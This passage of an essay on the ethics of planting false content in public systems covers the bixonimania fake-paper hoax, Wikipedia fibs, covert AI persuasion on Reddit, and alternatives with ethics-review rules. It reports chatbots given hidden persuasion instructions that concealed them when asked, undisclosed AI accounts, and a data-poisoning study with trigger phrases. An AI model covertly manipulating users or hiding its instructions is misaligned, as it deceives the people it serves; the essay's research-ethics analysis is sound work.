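These figures come from ordinary review, in which nobody had told the journals that anything was wrong. Researchers who planted a claim could alert the journals, so they should be able to do better. But planted papers are in one respect more dangerous than invented references. A careful editor who looks up an invented reference will find nothing, whereas the fake trial had a page on a real server, with a DOI and an abstract.

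Zhao and colleagues also found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent papers because other papers cite them. The bixonimania researchers may have added to this problem. Their fake trial cites three invented papers with "bixonimania" in their titles and attributes them to real dermatology journals, which had no part in the experiment. Withdrawing the trial does not delete any index entries for those three papers.

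Older evidence shows that publishers act faster when someone warns them. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022) describes a search for grammatical but nonsensical papers generated by simple computer programs. Cabanac and a colleague found 262, and publishers had not retracted 197 of them, although many had been in print for years. After the two reported their findings, several publishers retracted papers within months. Cases that were not complete nonsense took longer. His group also had about 1,400 other suspicious articles still to be read, so planted papers would take time from the few people who do this work.

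### False claims with a 48-hour limit

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, had a much better plan for removing the false claims he planted in Wikipedia. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), he inserted short "fibs" into articles about philosophers to see how quickly editors would correct them, then removed any that remained after 48 hours. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on Wikipedia* (2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half in that time, with a median response of two hours and 15 minutes. They marked some others as needing a source.

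The deadline mattered because at least half of the fibs were still in place when it came. The short median also suggests that editors who did not notice a fib early might not notice it for a long time. One fib that lasted until the deadline was that Bertrand Russell had published poems under the name Christian Bellows. Without the deadline, it could have lasted and spread like the "Brazilian aardvark." According to Wikipedia, a 17-year-old student invented this nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to an article in 2008 as a private joke. It stayed there for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses. Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers as a source for the nickname.

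In *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, Magnus also published the wording of each false claim, whether anyone had fixed it, and a link to the edit. Anyone who worries that a fib survived can look it up.

Magnus's method still made it harder for editors to clean up after him. An earlier experimenter, the professor Alexander Halavais, planted a handful of errors, including a false claim that a Disney film had won an Oscar for editing. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports that volunteers removed all of them within three hours. One possible reason is that editors who catch one bad edit can check everything else the same user did. Magnus tried to prevent this by making his fibs harder to connect, which gave a fairer test of whether editors could spot a single isolated error. The throwaway accounts in the Linux experiment also made cleanup harder.

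Magnus repeated the study and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023). Both studies would break Wikipedia's ban on even temporary damage to articles. Such a test was also safer in 2007 than it would be now, because a reader had to open the article within two days to be misled. Today a chatbot might retrieve the claim in those two days and repeat it to people who never visit Wikipedia, or a developer might copy the page to train a model.

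In a blog post about the repeat study, *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus considered whether people would get used to false statements from AI as they had to Wikipedia's errors. He cited a colleague's observation that Wikipedia had earned some of its acceptance by changing its culture and practices, and added that a chatbot does not have these in the same way. A researcher who withdraws a false claim from Wikipedia leaves a correction in the article's public history, where other editors can defend it, but a chatbot has no equivalent page to correct.

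### Whether an obvious joke is safeguard enough

Defenders of the bixonimania study can reply that its fake papers hardly needed cleaning up, because nobody who read them could have believed them. Osmanovic Thunström said the clues that the papers were fake were "incredibly clear." On this view, the fault lies with the companies whose chatbots ignored the clues and the authors who cited a paper they had not read.

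But like the label in the spider-plant example, most of the jokes are hidden from anyone who reads only the abstract. The machine-learning paper's abstract contains no jokes, though an expert might notice that it defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, a range that runs from green to red. The fake trial's abstract repeats that range and mentions skin types "Q and Z," although the standard scale runs from I to VI. Most people with itchy eyes would not catch this, though a dermatologist should have.

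The fake trial also contains weaker warnings than the machine-learning paper, which is the only one of the two to state that the whole paper is invented. The trial refers three times to "made-up" participants but never states that the disease is fictional. In the interview, Osmanovic Thunström ran these clues together as if they came from one paper. The dermatologists cited the trial, so they would not have seen the plainest warning even if they had read every word. They would have had to work out that the trial was fake from phrases like "the very made-up participants" or from the names of American television characters in the acknowledgments. They still should have been suspicious, but the missing declaration makes it less surprising that they weren't.

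A more basic difficulty is that chatbot users never saw the papers or the joking clues in them. The experiment was partly a test of whether a false claim would get through despite those clues, so the clues could protect users only if it didn't. The claim did get through, so the researchers misled the people the clues were supposed to protect. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of human filter and was understandably surprised to find none, but that was also a good moment to add a clearer warning.

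Cabanac's nonsense papers are further evidence against relying on absurdity. They were more obviously worthless than the bixonimania papers, yet most stayed in the literature for years.

A joke can provide material for a later fraud. In 2015, a satirical paper described a man with his heart in his abdomen, a condition it called Tin Man syndrome. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* explains that a medical journal published a supposedly real case in 2025 and retracted it after critics accused its authors of copying the images. One author admitted to Retraction Watch (2025) that the case was fake. The episode shows that a clear joke can cause work for editors ten years later. It does not prove that readers miss obvious satire, because as far as the evidence shows, nobody misunderstood the joke in good faith.

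Absurdity protects careful readers, and it made the hoax easy to prove once people looked. It also makes the researchers less blameworthy than someone who fakes a paper to sell a product. It is useful alongside a removal plan but does not adequately replace one.

### Deleting a false record or keeping it marked

Preprint servers usually don't delete a record, even when everyone agrees it is false. bioRxiv keeps withdrawn papers available, with a watermark and a notice explaining why they were withdrawn. Its editors argue that this preserves the scientific record and protects innocent people from accusations of wrongdoing. They remove a paper completely only in rare cases, such as when it endangers the public.

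Preprints.org removed the text of the fake trial but kept the title, the invented authors' names and a statement that the paper contained "fabricated and non-authentic content." That protects readers and chatbots from the false claims but also removes the evidence of what the researchers did. Without the original text, nobody could check how obvious the clues were or discover that one paper lacked the declaration that appeared in the other, so people who want to hold researchers to account have a strong interest in keeping the record.

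People can usually understand a marked record, but a program that collects text for training might keep the body of a paper and drop the watermark. It would make sense to move the full text of planted content to an archive, with a request that automated programs not copy it, and leave a short public page in its place. Some programs don't follow such requests, so every paragraph of the archived text should also carry a warning.

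The server's notice on *Bixonimania* doesn't indicate that the disease is invented, so a reader could reasonably conclude that somebody had faked a study of a real condition. The journal's retraction notice mentions a fictitious disease without naming it, so a person or program that searches for "bixonimania" may not find the correction. "Bixonimania does not exist; researchers invented it in 2024" would have been clearer in both places.

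Publicity has probably corrected the record better than either notice. The disease now has a Wikipedia article, and scholarly papers cite it as an example of AI's weaknesses. One of them, *Quo Vadis?* (2026), on AI and scientific discovery, still calls it an "apparently fabricated disease." The word "apparently" may only be academic caution, but a plain statement from the researchers on the original pages would have made it unnecessary. Publicity is also unreliable, since few planted papers are funny enough to make the news.

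### What a cleanup duty could require

Researchers who plant false content know exactly what they wrote and where they put it, which nobody knows about most false records. A cleanup duty would require researchers to use that knowledge.

Researchers could start by registering the study: before posting anything, they would give someone outside the team a sealed list of every item, its location and the account used to post it, along with the name of someone to call. Sealing the list would keep AI developers from preparing for the test. If something went wrong, the person holding the list could open it at once, and editors would not have to recheck everything from the same institution, as the Linux maintainers had to. When the study ended, the researchers would publish the list, as Magnus did.

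The removal date should depend on the result, as in the redesigned moth study. A team that also wants to test whether other authors will cite the claim should have to justify that separately, because it involves a new group of people and makes cleanup much harder. The server's operators must agree to the removal date beforehand.

The next step is to trace copies. An invented word makes this much easier. A simple search alert for "bixonimania" could have found the dermatologists' article soon after publication, when its authors might have been able to fix it by deleting one sentence. A claim in ordinary words, such as the one about Russell's poems, is much harder to trace. The search would also have to continue for some time after the planted content is removed, because copies can appear late. The dermatologists' article appeared more than six months after the fake trial, and the aardvark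 joke kept spreading for years.

Researchers could also send AI developers and Common Crawl a list of the pages, identifiers and distinctive phrases, ask them to exclude the material from future training, and test new models to see whether this worked. Developers have no obligation to comply. Even if researchers have no duty to remove copies beyond their reach, they know about this problem before they begin, so they should choose a claim that would do little harm if it circulated permanently. An invented eyelid condition comes fairly close to meeting that standard, but a false treatment for it does not, and the study did not need one.

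Finally, researchers could pay for the work they cause. A grant might set aside money for the server's staff, the journal's editors and anyone else who has to investigate. The amount would be hard to predict, so the funder could hold a deposit and return what was left after the tracing period. If volunteers don't want to be paid, the money could go to the project they maintain.

A team that plants a false paper on purpose has time to plan its removal and can budget for the cost. If that makes the study too expensive, the original plan probably relied on other people to do the work for free. Some researchers will consider this much cleanup excessive, because careless use of AI adds well over 100,000 invented references to the literature each year and hardly anyone has to clean them up. Two fake papers add very little to that, but the other errors are mostly accidents, and the people who make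 them often don't know they have done so.

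## Could the same be learned without planting anything?

Researchers who don't plant deceptive content in a public information system have none to clean up afterwards. Those who do plant it usually argue that people behave differently when they know about an experiment, so only a live public system gives valid results. A November 2026 study provides some of the best evidence on this claim, and both sides can cite it.

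For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot with web search and voice features like commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that tried to change their minds on the subject.

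The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The single conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

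One reason for the difference is that people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to everyone's version of the chatbot. Even so, 40 percent of those it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject.

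### What the tenfold difference shows

Defenders of covert experiments can point out that a more realistic study produced a different result. Most earlier evidence came from surveys that paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a persuasive chatbot. Predictions based on those surveys would have overestimated the effect of a secretly biased chatbot by a factor of about ten. Critics can reply that the researchers discovered this with volunteers on a private system, without entering a public forum.

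Realism doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two treatments also differed in length and timing. When the hidden persuader raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the single conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the single conversation immediately, while many people in the hidden persuasion group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to raise basic income in the day before the final survey, the effect of hidden persuasion was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. That comparison is not randomized, but it suggests that some of the effect had worn off.

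A defender could also object that the volunteers knew they were in a study and might have been on their guard. The researchers list this as a limitation. But the people who had the single conversation had received the same warning and still changed their minds. If knowing they were in a study made people hard to persuade, that conversation should have had a small effect too.

The result doesn't show that the Zurich team overestimated AI's persuasiveness on Reddit. Members of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so an AI account there never has to wait for a chance to persuade someone. In that respect, the forum is closer to the single conversation than to everyday chatbot use.

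A live study can be more realistic in some respects and less in others, so the choice of method depends partly on which kind of realism the study needs. Condom-Tibau and colleagues include three things in ecological validity: how closely the setting resembles the real platform, whether researchers measure the outcome they care about, and whether the participants resemble the platform's users. The Reddit experiment did well on setting and participants but measured persuasion by deltas, which may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The chatbot study had no community, but it measured people's views repeatedly over several months.

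### What the chatbot's users agreed to

Velez and his colleagues told volunteers how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. They do not list the topic or the secret instructions among their disclosures. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia classified the study as exempt. In simulated exchanges, the chatbot's default model did not reveal its instructions when asked, so a volunteer who asked whether it had an agenda might not have got a straight answer. This fits poorly with the Belmont Report's requirement to answer direct questions truthfully, although volunteers could presumably have asked the researchers instead.

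The paper does not describe a debriefing. This matters most for a pilot test run on the same volunteers a few weeks earlier. Whenever social media came up, some volunteers' chatbots argued that it was good for mental health, under instructions not to volunteer any harms, while others' gave a balanced account. Eight weeks after the pilot's main survey, the first group was still slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the final survey. Scientists disagree about how harmful social media is, so it is debatable whether the pilot made anyone's beliefs less accurate. Still, the researchers could have told everyone about both sets of instructions after the final survey without affecting the results.

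The method is also expensive. The team emailed almost five million voters to enroll 4,423 people. It paid participants $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, which could have cost about $100,000 over the eight weeks. A covert forum experiment is far cheaper, partly because researchers don't pay the subjects. Researchers with small budgets can fairly complain that the more ethical design may be out of their reach, but a lack of money is a weak reason to use people who haven't agreed to take part.

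### Replaying old arguments

Researchers can instead reuse what people have already written, which costs much less. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a safety report on a model released in early 2025, describes a test that used old posts from r/ChangeMyView and persuasive replies people had written to them. OpenAI had its models write new replies to the same posts, and human evaluators rated the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI estimated that a reply from one of its recent models had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of being more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply.

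According to Search Engine Journal, the forum's moderators called this a more ethical design than the Zurich team's. They had a point for the broadest version of the question, which is whether a language model can write more persuasive replies than most people on the forum. Some evidence on that was available before the Zurich team finished posting. A replay also lets researchers test every new model on the same posts, which no forum would tolerate as a live test.

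But evaluators judge how persuasive they find a reply. They may not have held the original poster's opinion, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. A replay also cannot show what happens after the first reply, when the poster might raise an objection or ask for a source.

The models may also have had an unfair advantage. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content. If a model had been trained on a thread, including the reply that won a delta, it might do better on that thread than on a new one. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only posts written after the model's training data ends.

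The people who wrote the old posts did not consent to this use. However, nobody lied to them or tried to change their views, so a replay avoids most of what critics objected to in the Reddit experiment.

### Planted posts that only volunteers can see

*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run an experiment on the real Reddit site without posting anything there. Volunteers install a browser extension that replaces selected posts and comments with ones the researchers have written. If a volunteer votes or comments on this material, the extension sends the action to the researchers' database instead of to Reddit. The page responds normally, and no other user sees the planted material.

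To check whether the result looked real, the researchers showed 219 volunteers two posts from a humor forum, in either their original or altered form. They warned some of the volunteers that the posts might have been altered. Those who saw the altered posts were not significantly more likely to notice anything unusual than those who saw the originals, even when warned.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The analysis could rule out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so there could still be a smaller but noticeable difference. The comparison was also odd because one of the two original posts was missing its title and text, which its author had deleted. Volunteers who saw the "authentic" version saw a gap where the joke should have been, which may have made the altered version look more normal by comparison.

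Researchers could adapt this method to approximate the Zurich experiment. Volunteers could agree to a study in which they post real opinions on a forum, knowing that some replies they see might not be genuine. The extension could then show each volunteer an AI-written reply that nobody else sees. The researchers would know exactly whom to debrief, and would not break a ban on posting undisclosed AI comments.

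The test would mainly lack the rest of the community. Other members could not challenge, support or report the AI's reply, and if the volunteer responded with their own story, only the researchers would see it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping material off the platform does not by itself settle questions of deception, consent and debriefing. They debriefed the volunteers in their own test.

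### Labelled bots and open platforms

Researchers can label a bot instead of hiding it. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* did this in two Reddit forums whose rules allow bots, though the label appeared only in the account profiles. In 2023, its bots posted 62 messages that questioned claims about climate change and often linked to evidence. The paper did not report changing the views of any climate change deniers, but it found that deniers tended to engage more constructively when a message included a source.

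The team's experience shows that a labelled bot can still burden the communities where it posts. The software replied whenever someone used certain terms, so 10 of its 16 messages in one forum were irrelevant. One replied to a mention of "chaos theory" that had nothing to do with climate. To earn the reputation scores that new accounts need, the researchers had first spent weeks posting in video game forums, whose members had no connection with the study. They also varied the bots' wording so that people would not feel they were talking to a bot, which partly defeated the purpose of the label.

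A clear label on every message would fix the last problem, but researchers would then learn how people respond to a known bot rather than one they mistake for a person. It is unclear how much this matters. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. If people respond similarly either way, researchers could use labelled bots to answer many questions about persuasion, but they still could not measure how well people detect hidden ones.

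Researchers could also use platforms that let outsiders change how they work. On Bluesky, for example, independent developers can offer their own feeds, apps and moderation services. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that researchers can use these to run experiments on a live network without the company's cooperation. A researcher could offer a feed, tell subscribers it is part of a study, and randomly vary how it ranks posts. Early studies have tried alternative feeds during major political events and a modified app meant to limit emotional manipulation.

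This approach lets researchers study real posts and real users, and gives them a practical way to ask for consent. It works best for studying how a platform selects and presents what people have already written. Researchers who want to test a fake post would still have to publish it, or show it only to volunteers through a modified app. Deception is no more acceptable on a platform with open software, since an invented persona misleads people on Bluesky as much as on Reddit. Even a study that only reorders posts can affect people who never subscribed, because subscribers may share what they see.

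Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate experimental methods on nine properties, including realism, control and compliance with ethical and legal rules. They conclude that existing methods cannot achieve high realism without sacrificing several of the others. The ratings are useful for choosing a method, but the researchers deliberately left out participants' welfare, so a good rating does not mean that a study treats people well.

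### Misleading volunteers and then correcting them

Some questions require researchers to deceive someone. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to learn whether a language model can make people believe something false. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

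The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised people's belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. People whose model had argued for the theory were then given a correction. They first read a statement that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. A second AI, which had the full transcript of their conversation, then rebutted each false claim.

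The correction reduced average belief by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than when they started. One volunteer in a later experiment began 49 percent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. The volunteer was 99 percent confident after talking to the persuasive model and 10 percent confident after the correction.

The fourth experiment also shows how researchers can study the spread of false claims without spreading any. For ethical reasons, the team did not ask participants to publish anything. Instead, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. Models that successfully promoted a conspiracy theory made people much more likely to believe it but only slightly more willing, if at all, to post in its favor. The researchers cite evidence that people's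 intention to share is a reasonable guide to what they actually share, though the two are not the same.

It is less certain that corrections last, because Costello and colleagues measured belief right after people had read a detailed rebuttal. The persuasive conversations had also increased trust in AI and, in an exploratory analysis, belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. The researchers do not report whether the correction reversed either effect.

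*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) provides better evidence of lasting correction. A week after 1,547 people had seen fake news about COVID-19 in a study and been debriefed in detail, the researchers contacted them again. False beliefs and memories about the stories had declined, and small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. People were also less likely to believe new fake stories, which suggests that a good debriefing may leave volunteers slightly less vulnerable to fake news than before.

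Other researchers are more cautious. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* says there is little evidence that debriefings work, even though US ethics boards require them. People can also hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented, which psychologists call belief perseverance. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes producing this effect with invented case studies of two firefighters, which suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters. Teaching people to recognize the bias and giving them arguments for the opposite view both helped reduce it. Telling people only that the material was false may therefore not be enough to correct their beliefs.

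These findings support deceiving volunteers more than deceiving the public, because researchers cannot send a detailed correction or follow-up survey to readers they cannot identify.

### False documents in a closed system

The closest substitute for planting documents is to put the false material into a training set that the researchers control. Computer scientists call this *data poisoning*. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on text that included malicious documents, without putting those documents on the public web. They found that a few hundred documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared, and that the number required was not much higher for larger models.

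Such experiments show what a model learns from a false document, and researchers can repeat them with different numbers of documents. They do not show whether a document posted online would get past a developer's filters and into a real training set. A trigger for gibberish is also quite different from a false medical claim, which competes with whatever else the model has learned about the subject. Researchers would need to test false claims directly, which they could also do in a closed training set.

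The chatbots in the bixonimania study probably found the disease by searching the web, so much of the study could have been done without training a model. A researcher can test how a model handles such a search by connecting it to a private search tool and including the fake paper among the results. This would show whether the model detects jokes, warnings or missing data, and the researcher could vary each in turn. It would not show how highly a commercial search engine would rank the paper.

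Researchers can also use material that is already public. They could test whether chatbots repeat discredited findings by asking about claims from retracted papers. They could measure how quickly chatbots pick up new information by following a genuine new paper that introduces an unusual term. These methods don't give researchers full control over what the document contains, but they add nothing false to the archive.

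Deceptive content from a closed study could also leak. If researchers publish a poisoned model or its training data without a clear warning, other people may reuse it.

### How the methods compare

The table includes the covert forum experiment for comparison. Its judgments about consent and leakage assume that researchers carry out each method carefully.

| Method | Realism | Consent | What enters the commons |
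|---|---|---|---|
| Covert accounts on a live forum | High for the setting, though researchers control little of it | None | Every planted comment |
| Custom-built chatbot | High for everyday chatbot use, but there is no community | Yes, without details of the persuasion | Nothing directly |
| Replay of old posts | Low, because evaluators stand in for the posters | None from the posters | Nothing |
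| Browser extension | Real site, but no real replies to planted material | Yes | Nothing, if the software works |
| Clearly labelled bots | High for reactions to a known bot | None, but people can ignore the bot | Every message |
| Volunteers misled and then corrected | Moderate, because researchers arrange the conversation | Yes, with a warning about accuracy | Nothing directly, though volunteers may repeat claims |
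| Experimental feed on an open platform | High for how people use a feed | Yes, from subscribers | Whatever subscribers share |
| Closed training set or private search tool | High for how a model handles a document, low for how it finds one | Usually not needed | Nothing, unless material leaks |

No substitute matches a covert experiment in every respect, but researchers can combine several. They could use a replay to identify the most persuasive replies, then use a browser extension to test a few of them on volunteers. If both methods gave similar results, a live test would add little evidence about whether the arguments persuade people.

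The same is true of code review. Researchers could recruit experienced maintainers, tell them that some patches in a private project contain deliberate flaws, and vary the number of flawed patches. Reviewers would probably be more careful than usual, so their results would show roughly how well review can work at its best. It would be strong evidence of a problem if they still missed many flaws, but if they caught nearly all of them, researchers would still not know how many tired reviewers miss on an ordinary day.

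### Questions that still seem to need a live system

Researchers can't easily test outside a live forum whether a community would notice hidden AI accounts. Detection depends on moderators, long-standing members and the platform's software, and a group of volunteers has none of these. Reddit shadow-banned many of the Zurich team's accounts, which no replay could have predicted. But the people whose defenses are being tested could authorize a live study. Moderators could agree that a few disguised accounts will appear at some point in the year, and the accounts could post harmless comments without invented life stories. This would still deceive ordinary members, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks each of them must consent.

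Another such question is how far a false paper would spread from a preprint server to search engines, chatbots and later papers. Researchers can test some of these steps separately. A server's chief editor could let a fake paper go through screening and stop it just before publication, which would test the screeners without misleading any readers. Researchers could test a chatbot by giving it a private search tool that returns the fake paper. Authors who cite papers without reading them are much harder to study this way, because someone who knows they are in a study is likely to check. For that step, tracing the spread of existing errors is probably the best alternative, though it cannot show exactly why an author made the mistake.

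Studying the long-term effects of hidden AI accounts also seems to require a real community. People who spend years in a forum with such accounts might become more cynical or stop posting. Neither the covert experiments on Reddit nor the chatbot study measured this. Velez and his colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the last one but cancelled it because the effect was so small. Researchers can study these changes without adding fake accounts by comparing forums that already have many with similar forums that have few. The comparison would be less conclusive than an experiment because forums that attract bots may differ in other ways.

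Finally, some institutions would behave better if they knew researchers were watching. Employers who discriminate are the standard example, and a company that quietly relaxed its chatbot's safety checks might be another. Researchers can often test a company's chatbot by asking it questions, without telling the company or posting anything in public. They would need to plant a document only if they suspected the company treated material on the open web differently from material a user supplied.

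## Who should review this research?

The two most criticized experiments both went to a university ethics board, but neither board prevented much. The University of Minnesota's board learned of the patches only after the researchers had sent them, and the University of Zurich's board gave advice that the researchers were free to ignore. Some people conclude that boards need a wider remit. Others would have computer scientists, the affected communities, or conferences and journals review the research instead.

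### Why ethics boards miss these studies

The US definition of a human subject ties protection to the people a study is about. In *The Menlo Report*, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) argued that this definition has confused computer scientists for years. Their report, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. They read the Common Rule as an attempt to protect anyone research might harm, and think its wording distracts people from that aim. They want boards to ask whether an activity has "human-harming potential," even if it has no human subjects. A fake medical paper would easily meet that test, because someone might act on it.

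A board could also read the existing definition more broadly. It covers manipulating a person's environment, and Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues think this could include manipulating someone's computer. But they also found that computing researchers often didn't know about the requirement to apply for review or assumed that it didn't concern them, and a board can only interpret the rule if someone applies.

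Even researchers who apply for ethics review may not get useful advice. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of a decade of security papers, describes an ethics committee that approved a study, most likely because the committee was unfamiliar with the ethical problems of such work. Other researchers had no committee to ask.

Boards also differ in how much power they have. According to TU Braunschweig's *Responsible research* (2025), Sweden requires approval from national authorities, while researchers elsewhere may have only voluntary guidelines from their institution or a professional association. Bielefeld University's *Guidance for applicants* says that "there is no obligation to submit an ethics application" and that scientists remain responsible for what they do. It adds that people often apply because a funder or publisher requires a review. Where a board only advises,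 funders and publishers may therefore have more influence than the university over whether a review happens.

A review board's remit may exclude the harms that matter most in a public information system. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that eight require ethics committees to consider a study's implications for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. The survey covered biomedical research, and committees that are permitted to consider these implications won't necessarily do so. Still, it shows that ethics review can work without the narrow American approach.

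### What conferences and publishers require

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the Minnesota paper in 2020. For its 2027 meeting, it requires every author to complete a field on ethics. Authors who experiment on live systems they don't own should explain how they limited the harm, which could include "wasting resources or employee time" and "upsetting or confusing owners, operators, or users." Both harms would apply to the kernel's reviewers, although some of them are volunteers rather than employees. The rule on live systems applies whether or not a study has human subjects, so it would also cover posting a fake paper on somebody else's preprint server.

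The symposium has a separate rule for studies that might involve human subjects or put people at risk. In the call for papers for its previous meeting, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, it asked authors to disclose any ethics board approval or waiver and to discuss how they had treated "participants and others who might have been affected." Wu and Lu could have satisfied the first request by reporting their board's finding, but the second would have been much harder to answer.

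The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, has relaxed its requirements. For 2026, USENIX required authors to attest that they had considered the ethics of their work and included an appendix about it, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if the statements were missing or inadequate. For 2027, USENIX only "strongly" encourages the appendix. The program committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, but it expects most papers to need little analysis and wants to focus on new or substantial risks. Planted content would usually pose such a risk.

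AI researchers are more likely to publish at a conference such as NeurIPS. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook applies to direct interactions "between a technical system and human participants," which includes an AI persona arguing with forum members. Authors must go through their institution's review process. If there is none, they can use an "equivalent informal process," such as asking their peers. This gives independent researchers a way to comply, but a start-up's review might then consist of a conversation between colleagues who want the study to go ahead.

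The NeurIPS rule has another gap. The Zurich researchers took their plan to an ethics committee, but disregarded some of its advice and later changed the design. They could still have claimed to meet a requirement to go through the relevant process. Under a better rule, authors would report what the reviewers recommended, whether they followed it, and what they changed afterwards.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences. Its policy on research with human participants (ACM, 2021) is meant to protect the rights and welfare of everyone who takes part in computing research. Anyone who submits a paper accepts the policy, and ACM warns that a violation may lead to a full retraction. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) lists several levels of penalty, which ACM applies after an investigation.

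ACM CCS, a security conference, says in its 2026 template for authors that a review board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show that research was ethical. ICML, a large AI conference, acknowledges that the standards for such boards vary between countries and institutions.

The table also includes the Linux kernel's guidelines for researchers, which the project adopted after the Minnesota experiment. Researchers may freely study public records, such as mailing lists and past patches, but must get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. Under the guidelines, developers have already agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones.

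| Rules | Who must follow them | What researchers must show | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Menlo Report* | Nobody, though it addresses academic, corporate and independent researchers | That they considered everyone the work might harm | Nothing |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2027 | Authors who submit papers | How they limited harm to people and to live systems | Rejection |
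| USENIX Security, 2027 | Authors who submit papers | An ethics discussion, if reviewers ask for one | Rejection |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Authors who submit papers | That they went through a formal or informal review | Loss of publication, a report to their institution, or other sanctions |
| ACM | Authors who submit to any ACM publication | That they respected participants' rights and welfare | Retraction and other penalties |
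| Linux kernel guidelines | Anyone who studies the kernel's developers | Agreement from each developer they experiment on | Maintainers can refuse their patches |

Most of these penalties matter only to people who want to publish an academic paper. The kernel's rules apply to everyone, but the project can enforce them only against people it has identified who still want to contribute.

### Conference committees usually act too late

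Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied how the four leading security conferences handle ethics in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). They analyzed 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers. Half were senior, and most of those had chaired a conference's program or ethics committee. IEEE and USENIX set up ethics committees in 2022, and interviewees attributed the trend partly to the argument over the Minnesota paper.

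According to interviews with committee chairs, an ethics review normally starts when a reviewer flags a paper. One or two members of the ethics committee read it, question the authors and make a recommendation. The committee cannot reject a paper itself, so the program chairs make the final decision.

This process depends on technical reviewers noticing ethical problems, and interviewees worried that they would miss some. One interviewee said that the papers with the most ethical problems are often "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable." A suggested remedy was for the committee to also check a random sample of unflagged papers. That would help with planted content, because researchers may sincerely believe that their study involves no people.

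Conference reviewers also see a study only after it has happened. If researchers found a security flaw and didn't report it, they can still do so while the paper is under review. But they can't give back the hours a code reviewer spent on a fake patch, or get a forum member's prior consent to a conversation that took place months ago.

NeurIPS (2026), in a call for ethics reviewers, describes its review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations. In past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. This is reasonable for a paper that fails to discuss how someone might misuse a model. It suits a covert experiment much less well, because the authors can revise only their account of what they did.

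Some junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an ethics committee about an idea before starting work. At least four senior researchers thought there weren't enough people to provide this. An earlier service had offered authors such advice, but it ended because few people used it. One explanation was that the researchers who wrote the most troubling papers hadn't realized they had anything to ask about. An optional service will therefore probably be used mostly by researchers who already recognize the ethical problems in their work.

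### Research outside universities

A company employee, a journalist or a hobbyist can plant a false page or a fake account as easily as an academic can, and usually has no ethics board. The conference rules also don't apply to a company that doesn't submit a paper. *The Menlo Report* is one of the few guidelines that address corporate and independent researchers directly, but it deliberately recommends no means of enforcement.

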